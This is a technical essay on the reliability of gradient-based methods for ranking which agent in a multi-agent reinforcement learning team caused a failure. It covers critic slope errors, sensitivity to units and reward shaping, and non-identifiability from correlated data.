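The ripple distorted the slope at one point but barely affected a step of 0.1. Saglam and Kalogerias use this property to train policies without differentiating the critic. They add random noise μu to the action, where u is drawn from a standard normal distribution and μ is the smoothing radius, and compute

[ Q̂(s, a + μu) − Q̂(s, a) ] / μ · u

The average of this quantity over many draws estimates the action gradient. They prove that the resulting policy gradient differs from the true one by at most

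B√p/(1 − γ) · [ ε/μ + Gμ ]

B is an upper limit on how fast the policy's actions change with its weights, and p is the number of action components. ε is the critic's root-mean-square value error at the perturbed actions, and G is an upper limit on how fast the true slope changes with the action. A small radius magnifies the value error, because the estimate divides a small difference by a small number, while a large radius makes the estimate average over the curvature of the true return.

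An intermediate step in the proof gives the same kind of bound for the slope in a single state, which is what attribution needs. For one action component, the slope error is at most ε/μ + Gμ. In the two-agent example, agent 2's slope is 2a2, so G = 2. If the value error ε is 0.01, the bound depends on the radius μ as follows.

| Radius μ | Part from value error | Part from curvature | Largest slope error |
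|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.002 | 10.002 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |

At a radius of 0.07, agent 2's estimated slope must lie between about 1.72 and 2.28. Agent 1's slope is constant, so only the value error affects its estimate, which lies between 2.86 and 3.14. Agent 1 therefore always ranks first, despite the ripple in the critic. These bounds depend on ε and G, which an investigator has to estimate, and this affects how to choose a radius for attribution.

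Saglam and Kalogerias tried radii from 0.025 to 0.125. Performance was similar at 0.1 and 0.125 and worsened as the radius shrank below that. They suggest that the critic wasn't accurate enough to support smaller radii, which fits the bound. Their method did significantly better than two standard algorithms in three of six simulated robot tasks and about as well in the others. They attribute the improvement to the gradient estimate because, they say, everything else matched TD3, the standard algorithm that differentiates its critic. However, the learning rate they list for their own actor is six times smaller than TD3's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient estimate. They also didn't measure the critic's slope errors.

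The version of the bound with G requires the true return to be smooth in the action. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) built a toy task where it isn't. The task has one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 for actions in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 for all others. They trained a standard critic with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. In their plots, the critic's values varied irregularly across the range of actions, and its slopes were noisy.

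The true slope in this task is zero everywhere except at the two edges of the interval, where it doesn't exist. Any nonzero slope the critic has elsewhere is therefore an error. But a perfect critic's slopes wouldn't be much more useful, because an agent just outside the interval would get a slope of zero even though a slightly different action would have earned the reward. Rewards for reaching a target or avoiding a collision often jump like this.

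Na and Lee's remedy, Soft DPG, also avoids differentiating the critic. It adds noise to the next action inside the temporal-difference target, so the critic learns the return of a slightly noisy policy. The resulting algorithm was competitive on ordinary benchmarks and better on most of the versions modified to have discrete rewards. The toy result is an illustration from one environment and doesn't include numerical slope errors.

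### Curvature scores and ReLU critics

The traceback of Shefin and colleagues uses the sign of the directional curvature D, which depends on second derivatives. A small value error limits the error in second derivatives even less than it limits the error in slopes. If we replace the sine in the faulty critic with a cosine, the extra term becomes 0.01 cos(500(a2 − 1)). The value error is still at most 0.01, and the slope at a2 = 1 is now exactly right. But the second derivative is 2 − 2,500 = −2,498 instead of 2, so agent 2's D is −9,992 instead of 8, and the traceback would ignore agent 2's influence.

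ReLU critics have the opposite problem, since they consist of linear pieces joined at creases. Such a critic could approximate a2² by straight lines between the points at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with an error of at most 0.0625 in that range. Its slope is 1.5 just below a2 = 1 and 2.5 just above it. Its second derivative is zero on both sides, although the true one is 2, because the slope changes only at the creases. Saglam and Kalogerias used ReLU critics, and Schramm and colleagues used a neural network with leaky ReLU units, which are also piecewise linear.

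If a program nevertheless reports a nonzero curvature for a ReLU critic, the curvature must come from another part of the computation, such as a smooth function applied to the actions before they enter the critic. Suppose an agent chooses between "attack" and "retreat", and the program computes the weight x on "attack" from a score z with the usual S-shaped logistic function. If the critic's cost is locally 4x, its second derivative with respect to z is

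4x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

This is 0.384 when x = 0.2 and −0.384 when x = 0.8. D is therefore positive when the agent puts less than half its weight on "attack" and negative when it puts more. Its sign contains no information about whether harm in the environment was accelerating.

Smooth activation functions give the critic curvature, but they don't make that curvature accurate. Kordabad, Brandner and colleagues (2025) extend compatibility to second derivatives in *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies*. They require a twice continuously differentiable critic and add a separate condition that fits the critic's curvature to that of the true Q.

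An investigator could also estimate curvature from the critic's values at a − h, a and a + h, which works across the creases. However, an error of up to ε in each value can change the estimate by as much as 4ε/h². With ε = 0.01 and h = 0.1, that is 4, enough to reverse the sign of agent 2's true curvature of 2. At h = 0.2 the largest error is 1, which is too small to reverse the sign.

### Blended actions

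Discrete actions raise a separate difficulty. Taking a derivative requires a continuous mixture of options instead of a single choice, and the Gumbel-softmax method is one way to produce it. The method adds random noise to each option's score, divides by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. A low temperature puts almost all the weight on one option, and raising it spreads the weight more evenly. The critic receives the resulting blend, such as 70% "attack" and 30% "retreat".

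No agent took that blended action. If the training data contain only actual choices, the critic has learned the costs of pure "attack" and pure "retreat" and only interpolates between them. Let x be the weight on "attack", and suppose the true costs are 0 for "retreat" and 1 for "attack". The critics x and x + 4x(1 − x) both match these costs exactly. At x = 0.7, their slopes are 1 and −0.6, so slightly increasing the weight on "attack" raises the predicted cost under the first critic and lowers it under the second.

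Lowering the temperature moves the blend closer to a real choice, but the slope there can still be wrong. At x = 1, the two critics have slopes of 1 and −3. Comparing the critic's outputs for the two pure options avoids the problem, since both critics give a difference of 1. This requires one evaluation per option, which takes little compute when each agent has only a few options.

### Why can inaccurate slopes still train good policies?

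Methods that follow critic gradients have trained many successful policies, which is evidence that the critics' slopes contain useful information. D'Oro and Jaśkowski call it surprising that ordinary critics lead to reasonably good policies when their slopes are so far from the true ones. But training can tolerate slope errors that would make attributions unreliable.

Training averages slopes over many states. Suppose the slope error is a ripple that reaches 5, so its root-mean-square size is about 3.5, and that errors in different states are independent. Averaged over a batch of 256 states, the size that Saglam and Kalogerias used, the typical error is 3.5/16, or about 0.22. An investigator who asks which agent mattered at one moment of one failure uses the slopes in a single state, where the typical error is still about 3.5.

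Failures also tend to involve unusual states, which contribute little to the average slope error. If a state accounts for one in a thousand visits, a slope error of 5 there adds at most 0.005 to that average. Training could go well for a long time without correcting that error.

Errors that all point the same way don't average out, but training can correct them in another way. If the critic wrongly predicts that a higher action would help, the actor moves towards higher actions, the environment returns lower rewards than predicted, and the critic learns from them. Attribution uses the gradient of a finished critic once, with no later step to test whether the slope was right.

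An actor can also improve without knowing the relative sizes of the slopes, so good returns are weak evidence that the slopes are accurate. In the two-agent example, both agents would still lower their actions if the estimated slopes were 1 and 6, and small steps in that direction would reduce the true cost. But a ranking based on those estimates would put the agents in the wrong order. The Ant results of Schramm and colleagues also support this conclusion, since changing how the critic learned its slopes made little difference to the overall returns.

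For teams, successful training is evidence of accuracy for only some of the critics' gradients. In MADDPG, each actor follows the slope of its own critic along its own action. The traceback of Shefin and colleagues relies on the slope of agent i's critic along agent j's action, which no actor followed, and their probe critics were not used to train any actor. If the agents share a reward, an investigator can at least compare agent i's critic with agent j's own critic, because both estimate the same return and should have the same slope along agent j's action. A large difference means at least one of them is wrong.

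## Does the ranking change when only the units or the reward change?

A ranking can change when engineers record the same actions in different units or add certain bonuses to the reward, even if every slope is exactly right and the agents, the environment and the team's behaviour stay the same.

Changing only a network's weights doesn't affect its gradients with respect to the inputs if the network still computes the same function. Suppose an engineer multiplies the weights and bias going into one ReLU unit by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The outputs don't change, and a derivative with respect to an input depends only on the function, so every action gradient and state gradient stays the same. This property is called implementation invariance, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) describe in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* as the requirement that networks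 with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions. It does not guarantee that attributions stay the same when the inputs themselves change.

### Action units

In the two-agent example, the cost is 3a1 + a2² and the slopes are 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Suppose the log instead records agent 2's action as u = a2/2, so one unit of u equals two units of a2. The cost is now 3a1 + 4u², and agent 2's action is u = 0.5. Its slope is 8u = 4, so agent 2 now ranks above agent 1. Any unit more than 1.5 times the original would also rank agent 2 first.

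The chain rule gives the general result. If a = φ(u) and each action is a single number, then

slope in u = C′(a) · φ′(u)

second derivative in u = C″(a) · φ′(u)² + C′(a) · φ″(u)

If an action has several components, let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂aᵢ/∂uⱼ. The gradient becomes Jᵀg, and the Hessian becomes JᵀHJ + Σₖ gₖ∇²aₖ, where gₖ is the slope with respect to aₖ and ∇²aₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of aₖ with respect to u. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives similar rules for network weights, and the same calculus applies to actions.

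For a change of units by a factor c, φ′ = c and φ″ = 0. The table shows the effect on agent 2, where c = 2. Shefin and colleagues use the edge score, computed here for a single time step, to choose the arrows of a contagion graph.

| Quantity for agent 2 | In units of a2 | In units of u | Grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (G) | 2 | 4 | c |
| Second derivative | 2 | 8 | c² |
| Directional curvature (D) | 8 | 128 | c⁴ |
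| Edge score (D × G) | 16 | 512 | c⁵ |

The edge score grows as the fifth power of the unit, so doubling the unit multiplies the score by 32. Suppose arrows from two agents into a third have equal scores, and the cutoff is half the highest score. Enlarging one source agent's unit by 15% slightly more than doubles its arrow's score (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), and the other arrow falls below the cutoff and disappears. The fifth power assumes that the D in the edge score is the plain g·Hg. If the unexplained tilde on that D means division by G², the score grows as the cube of the unit, and doubling the unit multiplies it by 8.

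If all the agents use the same unit, changing it multiplies all their scores by the same factor and does not change their ranking. The problem is therefore less serious for teams of identical agents, such as those in the experiments of Shefin and colleagues. It is more serious for mixed teams, such as a drone that sets its thrust and a truck that sets its steering angle, because thrust and steering angle have no common unit.

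Even a single agent's score can combine several units. The vehicle in the earlier example scored 10 because its slopes were 6 for steering and 8 for throttle. If the steering slope is 6 per degree, it becomes about 344 per radian, and the vehicle's score also rises to about 344.

When inputs have different units, the choice of units can even reverse the sign of D. Suppose the vehicle's cost has a second derivative of 1 along steering and −1 along throttle, with no interaction between them. Then D = 6² × 1 − 8² × 1 = −28. Doubling the steering unit raises the steering slope to 12 and its second derivative to 4, so D = 12² × 4 − 8² × 1 = 512. The traceback counts only steps where D is positive, so it would now include a step it previously ignored.

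### Squashed actions

Many actors end in a function such as tanh, which keeps the action within fixed limits. A program can then differentiate the critic with respect to either the final action or the unbounded number u that enters the tanh. Suppose agent 2's action can't exceed 1.2, so that a2 = 1.2 tanh(u). At a2 = 1, φ′ is 0.367 and φ″ is −0.611, which gives

slope in u = 2 × 0.367 = 0.733

second derivative in u = 2 × 0.367² + 2 × (−0.611) = −0.953

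D = 0.733² × (−0.953) ≈ −0.51

D was +8 when measured along a2, so the same influence at the same moment is "accelerating" along a2 and "damping" along u. Both descriptions are correct. The cost rises faster as a2 increases, but equal steps in u move a2 less as a2 approaches its limit, and here the second effect is stronger.

For the cost a2², the sign becomes negative when the action exceeds about 58% of its limit. If the limit were 2 instead of 1.2, D along u would be +13.5.

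Squashing also reduces the slope near a limit. At a2 = 1.19, the slope is 2.38 along a2 but only about 0.05 along u. Measured along u, a motor stuck near full power would have almost no influence, even though a small change in its power could have a large effect.

The sign can flip because of the term C′(a) · φ″(u), which is zero wherever the slope C′(a) is zero. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a similar gradient term drops out of the Hessian at a minimum, where studies of network weights usually measure curvature. A failure investigation can't rely on the term vanishing, because an agent with a slope of zero has no influence to rank.

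Discrete actions raise the same issue because the temperature, which divides the scores, acts as a unit. In the earlier "attack" or "retreat" example, the cost was linear in the weight on "attack", so the whole second derivative came from φ″. For the same blend of options, halving the temperature doubles the slopes with respect to the scores and multiplies D × G by 32. Shefin and colleagues suggest a scheduled temperature as one way to get more faithful derivatives for discrete actions. Results from a program that differentiates with respect to the scores aren't comparable across temperatures.

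### Multiplying slopes by displacements

The slope multiplied by how far the action moved stays the same when the units change. Suppose that without the failure the agents would have chosen a1 = −0.05 and a2 = 0.9, instead of 0 and 1. The products are 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for agent 1 and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for agent 2. If agent 2's action is measured in u = a2/2, its slope is 4 and its displacement is 0.05, so the product is still 0.2. The factor that multiplies the slope also divides the displacement. Kristiadi and colleagues give the general form, in which the product of a function's derivatives and a small displacement vector is the same in all coordinates.

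For a curved change such as tanh, this holds only to first order. A movement from 0.9 to 1 becomes 0.226 in the squashed coordinate, and the product is 0.166 instead of 0.2, a disagreement of 17%. For a movement from 0.99 to 1, the product is 0.0196 instead of 0.02, a disagreement of about 2%.

The displacement must be a difference between two actions, because multiplying the slope by the recorded action makes the result depend on where the scale has its zero. In the two-agent example, that product is 0 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If the log records agent 1's action as a1 + 1, its recorded value becomes 1 and the product becomes 3, which moves agent 1 from last place to first.

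Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this problem on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had the same weights, outputs and raw gradients, but multiplying the gradient by the input produced different heat maps.

Methods that measure inputs from a reference point, such as integrated gradients, passed or failed depending on the reference. An all-black image passed because subtracting 1 shifted the reference along with the data, whereas an image of zeros failed. When the researchers added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the heat maps of most attribution methods, including integrated gradients with the black reference.

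Moving an action's zero point also leaves raw action gradients and D unchanged, because adding a constant to the action changes neither the critic's slope nor its curvature. The displacement product doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero either, but it requires choosing a reference action, the one the agent would otherwise have taken.

### Scaling one agent's reward

When agents have separate rewards, as MADDPG allows, multiplying agent i's reward by a positive constant c multiplies its true Q-function, Qi, and every slope of Qi by c. This doesn't change the order of the agents that influence agent i most, but it can change how influences on agent i rank against influences on other agents.

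Suppose agent 3's critic has a slope of 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, while agent 4's critic has a slope of 1 for agent 1 and 2.5 for agent 2. The strongest influence is agent 1's on agent 3. If an engineer multiplies agent 4's reward by 10, the slopes in its critic become 10 and 25, and the strongest influence is now agent 2's on agent 4. Agent 4 has no reason to behave differently, because it still prefers the same outcomes.

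The edge score is even more sensitive, since D grows as c³ and D × G as c⁴. The contagion graph still keeps the same arrows, because it compares each edge score only with those of other edges into the same agent. The labels on the arrows can change, however, because the influence score grows with the receiving agent's reward scale and the critical rate depends on a threshold for G. Shefin and colleagues suggest a threshold such as the episode median. If that median combines several receiving agents, those with larger reward scales will exceed it more often. None of this applies if the whole team shares one reward and every critic uses the same scale for it.

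### Shaping the reward

Engineers often add bonuses for progress to speed up learning, a practice known as shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a kind of bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape in which the bonus is the discounted change in height, so an agent can't profit by going round in circles.

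Adding up the discounted bonuses from state s₀ onwards gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The new critic should therefore learn Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state this result for any policy in problems with finitely many states and actions. The cancellation doesn't depend on who chose the actions, so it also holds for a team with fixed policies.

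The potential Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so shaping doesn't change the action gradient or any ranking of agents based on it. But the state gradient changes by −∇Φ(s), and the designer can choose Φ freely. Suppose Q has a slope of 4 along a robot's battery level and −1 along its distance from a target, so battery level ranks first. If the designer adds shaping with a potential of four times the battery level, the best policies stay the same, but the slopes become 0 and −1, and battery level appears not to matter.

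An investigator can't detect the potential by watching the team. Wiewiora proved that a learner trained with shaping makes the same updates as one trained without it whose table of Q-values starts higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state, as almost all common policies do. Yet their Q-values differ by Φ(s) throughout training. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions are typically compatible with the same policy.

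The advantage, Q minus V, avoids this problem because shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s). In the Atari heat maps of Wang and colleagues, a different potential could have changed the map for V but not the one for the advantage. An investigator can therefore rank inputs by their effect on the choice between actions by differentiating the advantage, or the difference between Q for two actions. These scores do not reflect inputs that make a situation good or bad regardless of what the agents do.

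The protection for action gradients depends on the bonuses adding up to −Φ(s₀), which happens only if the episode continues indefinitely or ends in a state with zero potential. Skalse and colleagues show that if a recording stops after n steps, a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. Earlier actions help determine sₙ, so this term can change their slopes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps remaining, γⁿ is about 0.61, far from negligible. A probe critic fitted to observed returns from shortened episodes could have this problem.

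### Shifted logits in image classifiers

Image classifiers have a similar ambiguity. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same function g(x) to every logit. This changes every logit's gradient by ∇g(x) but leaves the probabilities the same, because they depend only on differences between logits. Since g can be any differentiable function, the gradient of a single logit can have almost any pattern. Subtracting Φ(s) from Q for every action has the same effect on state gradients.

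This raised the question of why the gradients of ordinary classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like. They tested this by training a network to make that implicit model worse. The network's accuracy on a standard set of images fell only from 78.0% to 74.9%, but its gradients were the worst among four networks at identifying pixels that could be removed without harming the classification. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

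*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) complicates this advice. It found that gradient methods gave significantly different results for logits and probabilities, and that logits located the relevant part of an image better. A score that could in principle be arbitrary may therefore work well in networks trained in the usual way. Critics, however, are often deliberately trained with shaped rewards, so a large change to the state gradient is more likely in practice.

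*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) states the assumption behind these rankings, that inputs with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction, and proposes a way to test it on real datasets. Pixels share a brightness scale, which makes their gradients comparable, but a steering angle and an engine's thrust have no common scale.

### Choosing a metric

The remedy is to state how large a movement in each action counts as one unit, and to keep that definition when the coordinates change. Mathematically, this definition is a metric, a matrix M that gives a small movement δ the length √(δ·Mδ). An agent's score is then the fastest rise in cost per unit of that length:

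score = √(g·M⁻¹g)

If M is the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary norm of the gradient. When a = φ(u), M becomes JᵀMJ, where J is the Jacobian of φ. In the two-agent example, let M = 1 for a2. If we replace a2 with u = a2/2, both the slope and M become 4, so the score is √(4 × 4/4) = 2, as before.

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that a metric is always present, but that programs usually leave it out, which amounts to setting it to the identity. When the coordinates change, standard software then applies the chain rule to the gradient without transforming the metric. A consistent calculation transforms both, and also corrects the Hessian when the change of coordinates is nonlinear. In the tanh example, this correction changes the second derivative from −0.953 to 0.269, and using M⁻¹g in place of g restores D to 8.

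Kristiadi and colleagues show that any metric gives consistent results if it is transformed correctly, so choosing one requires grounds other than consistency. The next table applies three choices of metric to the two-agent example. It assumes that agent 1's action ranges from −1 to 1 and agent 2's from −1.2 to 1.2, and that the actions' standard deviations in fault-free runs are 0.1 and 0.5, respectively.

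| What counts as one unit of movement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of the original actions | 3 | 2 | Agent 1 |
| The full range of the action | 6 | 4.8 | Agent 1 |
| One standard deviation in fault-free runs | 0.3 | 1.0 | Agent 2 |

The full range suits a fault that could push an action anywhere within its limits, while the standard deviation suits ordinary variation. An investigator should therefore report the metric with the ranking, and preferably choose the metric before seeing which agent comes first. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They organise these methods around five choices. The closest to a metric is the perturbation distribution, which defines the neighbourhood that counts as local.

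If the metric uses standard deviations, they should be computed from fault-free runs. An agent with a jammed motor repeats the same action, so the standard deviation of its actions during the failure is zero, and its score would be zero too.

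## Can the training data show which agent has the influence?

The training data often can't show which agent has the influence. If the agents' actions always change together in the data, critics that fit every record equally well can rank the agents differently, and more data of the same kind won't settle which ranking is right. Statisticians call each agent's influence non-identifiable in this case, meaning that the data are consistent with more than one value of it.

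### Two critics that fit the same data

In the two-agent example, with its cost of 3a1 + a2² and slopes of 3 and 2, suppose a1 varies in the logs but a2 always equals 1 + a1, perhaps because both agents follow the same radio signal. Now consider the critics

Ĉ(a1, a2) = 3a1 + a2² + c(a2 − 1 − a1)

for different values of the constant c. The last term is zero for every joint action in the logs, so all these critics predict the logged costs perfectly. Their slopes, however, are 3 − c and 2 + c.

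| c | Slope for agent 1 | Slope for agent 2 | Sum | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true cost) | 3 | 2 | 5 | Agent 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Agent 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 6 | 5 | Agent 2 |

The sum is always 5 because the cost rises at that rate when both actions increase together, and the logs contain plenty of examples of this. They contain no example of one action changing while the other stays the same.

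This problem is worse than the ripple described earlier, which caused a small value error that could have been detected with enough precise data. Here the value error on the logs is exactly zero for every c, even with unlimited data and no noise. Testing the critic on held-out episodes doesn't help if a2 = 1 + a1 in those episodes too. Temporal-difference learning doesn't help either, because the extra term is also zero for the next joint action in the target.

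In general, the data determine the gradient only along directions in which the data vary. If ten agents all set their actions as linear functions of two shared signals, the joint action varies in only two directions, and the data leave eight independent combinations of the ten slopes undetermined.

Training still produces some value of c, which depends on the network's initial weights and on any penalty the engineers add. Suppose they fit a locally linear critic with a small penalty on the squares of its slopes, as in ridge regression. Among slopes that add up to 5, the penalty is smallest when both are 2.5. If the log records agent 2's action as u = a2/2, the slopes become 4 for a1 and 2 for u, which is only 1 per unit of a2. If it records u = 2a2, they become 1 for a1 and 2 for u, which is 4 per unit of a2. Changing the units therefore changes the function the critic learns, as well as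 rescaling the slopes as described in the previous section.

### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses this freedom to alter explanations deliberately. It proves that if a classifier's data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, another classifier can match its output everywhere on that surface but have almost any chosen gradients. For flat surfaces, the construction adds multiples of expressions that are zero on the data, just as c(a2 − 1 − a1) is zero on the logs.

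Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so the bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision. The gradient then becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender now appears almost irrelevant, although the bank discriminates as before.

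Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers to give nearly the same outputs as the originals while their heat maps formed the number 42. The manipulation worked on test images and changed accuracy by only about 0.2 percent, which shows that real networks can give misleading gradients. The experiment doesn't measure how misleading gradients are after ordinary training, but Anders and colleagues argue that the gradient components pointing away from the data are then "essentially chosen at random".

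Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the data, which they estimate from neighbouring data points or with a second network. The resulting heat maps were less noisy and much harder to manipulate. In the two-agent example, the data lie along the direction in which both actions increase equally, and projecting either (3, 2) or (2, 3) onto it gives (2.5, 2.5). Both critics now give the same result, but only because the projection has removed the difference between the agents. The projection therefore prevents an arbitrary ranking but doesn't show which agent has more influence.

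### Why do teams produce such data?

In causal inference, positivity requires every action being compared to have a nonzero probability in every situation where the comparison applies. Ranking agents therefore requires each agent's action to vary while the state and the other agents' actions stay the same.

Trained teams often violate this condition because their policies are nearly deterministic and respond to the same observations. Suppose both agents react to their distance d from an obstacle, with a1 = d and a2 = 1 + d. If d is also an input to the critic, the critic can include the terms

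c1(a1 − d) + c2(a2 − 1 − d)

without changing any prediction on the data. The slopes are then 3 + c1 and 2 + c2, and since c1 and c2 can take any values, even the sum of the slopes is undetermined. Since a centralised critic receives every agent's observations, this happens by default when the policies are deterministic functions of them.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, makes a similar point about teams of language models in which a coordinating model decides whether to start another agent. Each log contains only the choice the coordinator made. The effect of that choice, given the preceding history, can't be identified unless both choices occur after comparable histories or the investigator makes further assumptions about the system's structure. Zhang argues this informally, without a proof.

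### How much does exploration noise help?

Adding independent random noise to each agent's action restores positivity near the policy, because a1 then sometimes changes while a2 doesn't. A linear regression shows how much data this takes. If the investigator regresses the return on the agents' noise, the standard error of each slope is approximately

σR / (σa × √n)

where σR is the standard deviation of the return noise (the variation in returns that the actions don't explain), σa is the standard deviation of the action noise, and n is the number of samples.

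With a return noise of 5, an action noise of 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the standard error of each estimated slope is 5/(0.1 × 100) = 0.5, which is too large to rank slopes of 3 and 2 reliably. The standard error of their difference is about 0.71, so the true difference of 1 is only 1.4 standard errors, and the estimates would come out in the wrong order about 8% of the time. About 20,000 samples would make the difference equal to two standard errors, and a million would reduce the standard error of each slope to 0.05, which is ample. If the slopes were 3 and 2.9, it would take two million samples to make their difference equal to two standard errors.

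The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The noise is independent across agents and time steps, and of everything else that affects the return.
- The return is roughly linear in the actions over the range of the noise.
- All the samples come from one fixed policy, and from states where the slopes are nearly the same.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If only one recorded step in a thousand resembles the state under investigation, a million steps contain 1,000 useful samples, which give a standard error of about 1.6. A neural network can reduce this error by learning from related states, but only if the slopes there are similar. Doubling the action noise also reduces the required number of samples by a factor of four, but it makes the linear approximation less accurate and the team's behaviour less safe.

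If the agents' noise is correlated, the difference between their slopes quickly becomes harder to estimate. The table shows the standard errors for 10,000 samples, with the same return noise of 5 and action noise of 0.1.

| Correlation between the agents' noise | Each slope | Difference between slopes | Sum of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 2.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 0.50 |
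| 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined | 0.50 |

The sum stays accurate throughout, while the difference, which decides the ranking, becomes unusable well before the correlation reaches 1.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for teams whose agents act in a fixed order and share one reward. The method uses ridge regression to fit the reward as a sum of one term per agent, then compares the reward predicted for an agent's action with the average over its alternatives. The bound on the variance due to reward noise has N times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the action data in its denominator, where N is the number of recorded runs. This eigenvalue measures variation in the direction where the data vary least. In the two-agent regression, the corresponding quantity is σa²(1 − ρ), which falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 as the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.99.

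The bound covers only directions with nonzero variation, because the ridge penalty determines the estimate in the others. A separate bound on bias covers any resulting error, and it depends on the fitted model's errors at joint actions that the batch may not contain. Slopes can therefore have small standard errors and still be wrong, and several critics trained with the same penalty can agree on a wrong ranking.

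Small independent noise also rarely makes agents depart from the policy in a coordinated way. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) describes a task in which two agents must push the same box to a wall, and a single agent barely moves it. Ordinary QMIX training failed the task, and the box positions hardly varied during it. A critic trained on those data would have little evidence that one agent's push matters a great deal when the other is pushing too.

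Engineers usually turn exploration noise off after training. Logs from a deployed team, or from frozen policies like those used to fit the HATRPO probe critic, then contain only the policies' own randomness.

### State variables missing from the critic

An influence can also be misjudged when the actions vary enough but the critic lacks a variable that affects both an action and the return. This is confounding. Suppose a robot team's floor is rough half the time, and a rough floor adds 0.5 to the cost whatever the agents do. Agent 2 chooses a2 = 0.9 on a smooth floor and 1.1 on a rough one, with exploration noise of 0.1 on top, while agent 1's action has nothing to do with the floor. If the critic doesn't receive the floor's condition, it attributes part of the cost of rough floors to agent 2. With plenty of data, the estimated slope for agent 2 approaches

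2 + 0.5 × 0.05/0.02 = 3.25

where 0.05 is the covariance between a2 and roughness (coded as 0 or 1) and 0.02 is the variance of a2. Agent 1's slope is still 3, so agent 2 wrongly ranks first. More samples only make the wrong answer more precise.

If the critic receives the floor's condition as an input, the estimate goes back to 2. The same happens if the log stores the noise separately and the investigator regresses the return on the noise alone, since the floor doesn't affect the noise. Without any noise, however, a2 is entirely predictable from the floor's condition, so adding that condition as an input leaves the slope undetermined. Including a variable to avoid bias can therefore leave the slopes undetermined, so the investigator needs variation in the actions that doesn't come from the state.

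Amato's warning about critics that ignore observation histories also applies here. If agents act on what they observed earlier, their histories can be a confounder, and a critic that sees only the current state can't account for it. Zhang describes the same problem for a coordinating language model, because a simple association between its decisions and the team's reward mixes different histories. For example, if the coordinator starts extra agents mainly for hard tasks, starting them will appear to cause failures.

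### Dividing the team's value among agents

Some methods give each agent its own part of the critic, which seems to offer a direct measure of its contribution. VDN (value decomposition networks) writes the team's value as a sum,

Qtot = Q1(τ1, a1) + … + QN(τN, aN)

where τi is agent i's history of observations and actions. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in *QMIX* (2018), combines the terms with a mixing network whose output never falls when one of the terms rises. Each agent can then choose the action with the highest Qi, and the joint choice also maximises Qtot. Rashid and colleagues point out that each Qi is strictly a utility, since it doesn't by itself estimate an expected return.

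Training fits only the sum of the agents' utilities. If two agents have utilities of 6 and 4 in some state, utilities of 1 and 9 give the same total. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) prove in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* that, for VDN, the fit determines each agent's utilities only up to an added term wi(xi), where xi is the agent's observation and these terms add up to zero across agents. They assume that each observation reveals the underlying state, so the terms can differ from state to state. Ranking agents by the size of their utilities is therefore arbitrary.

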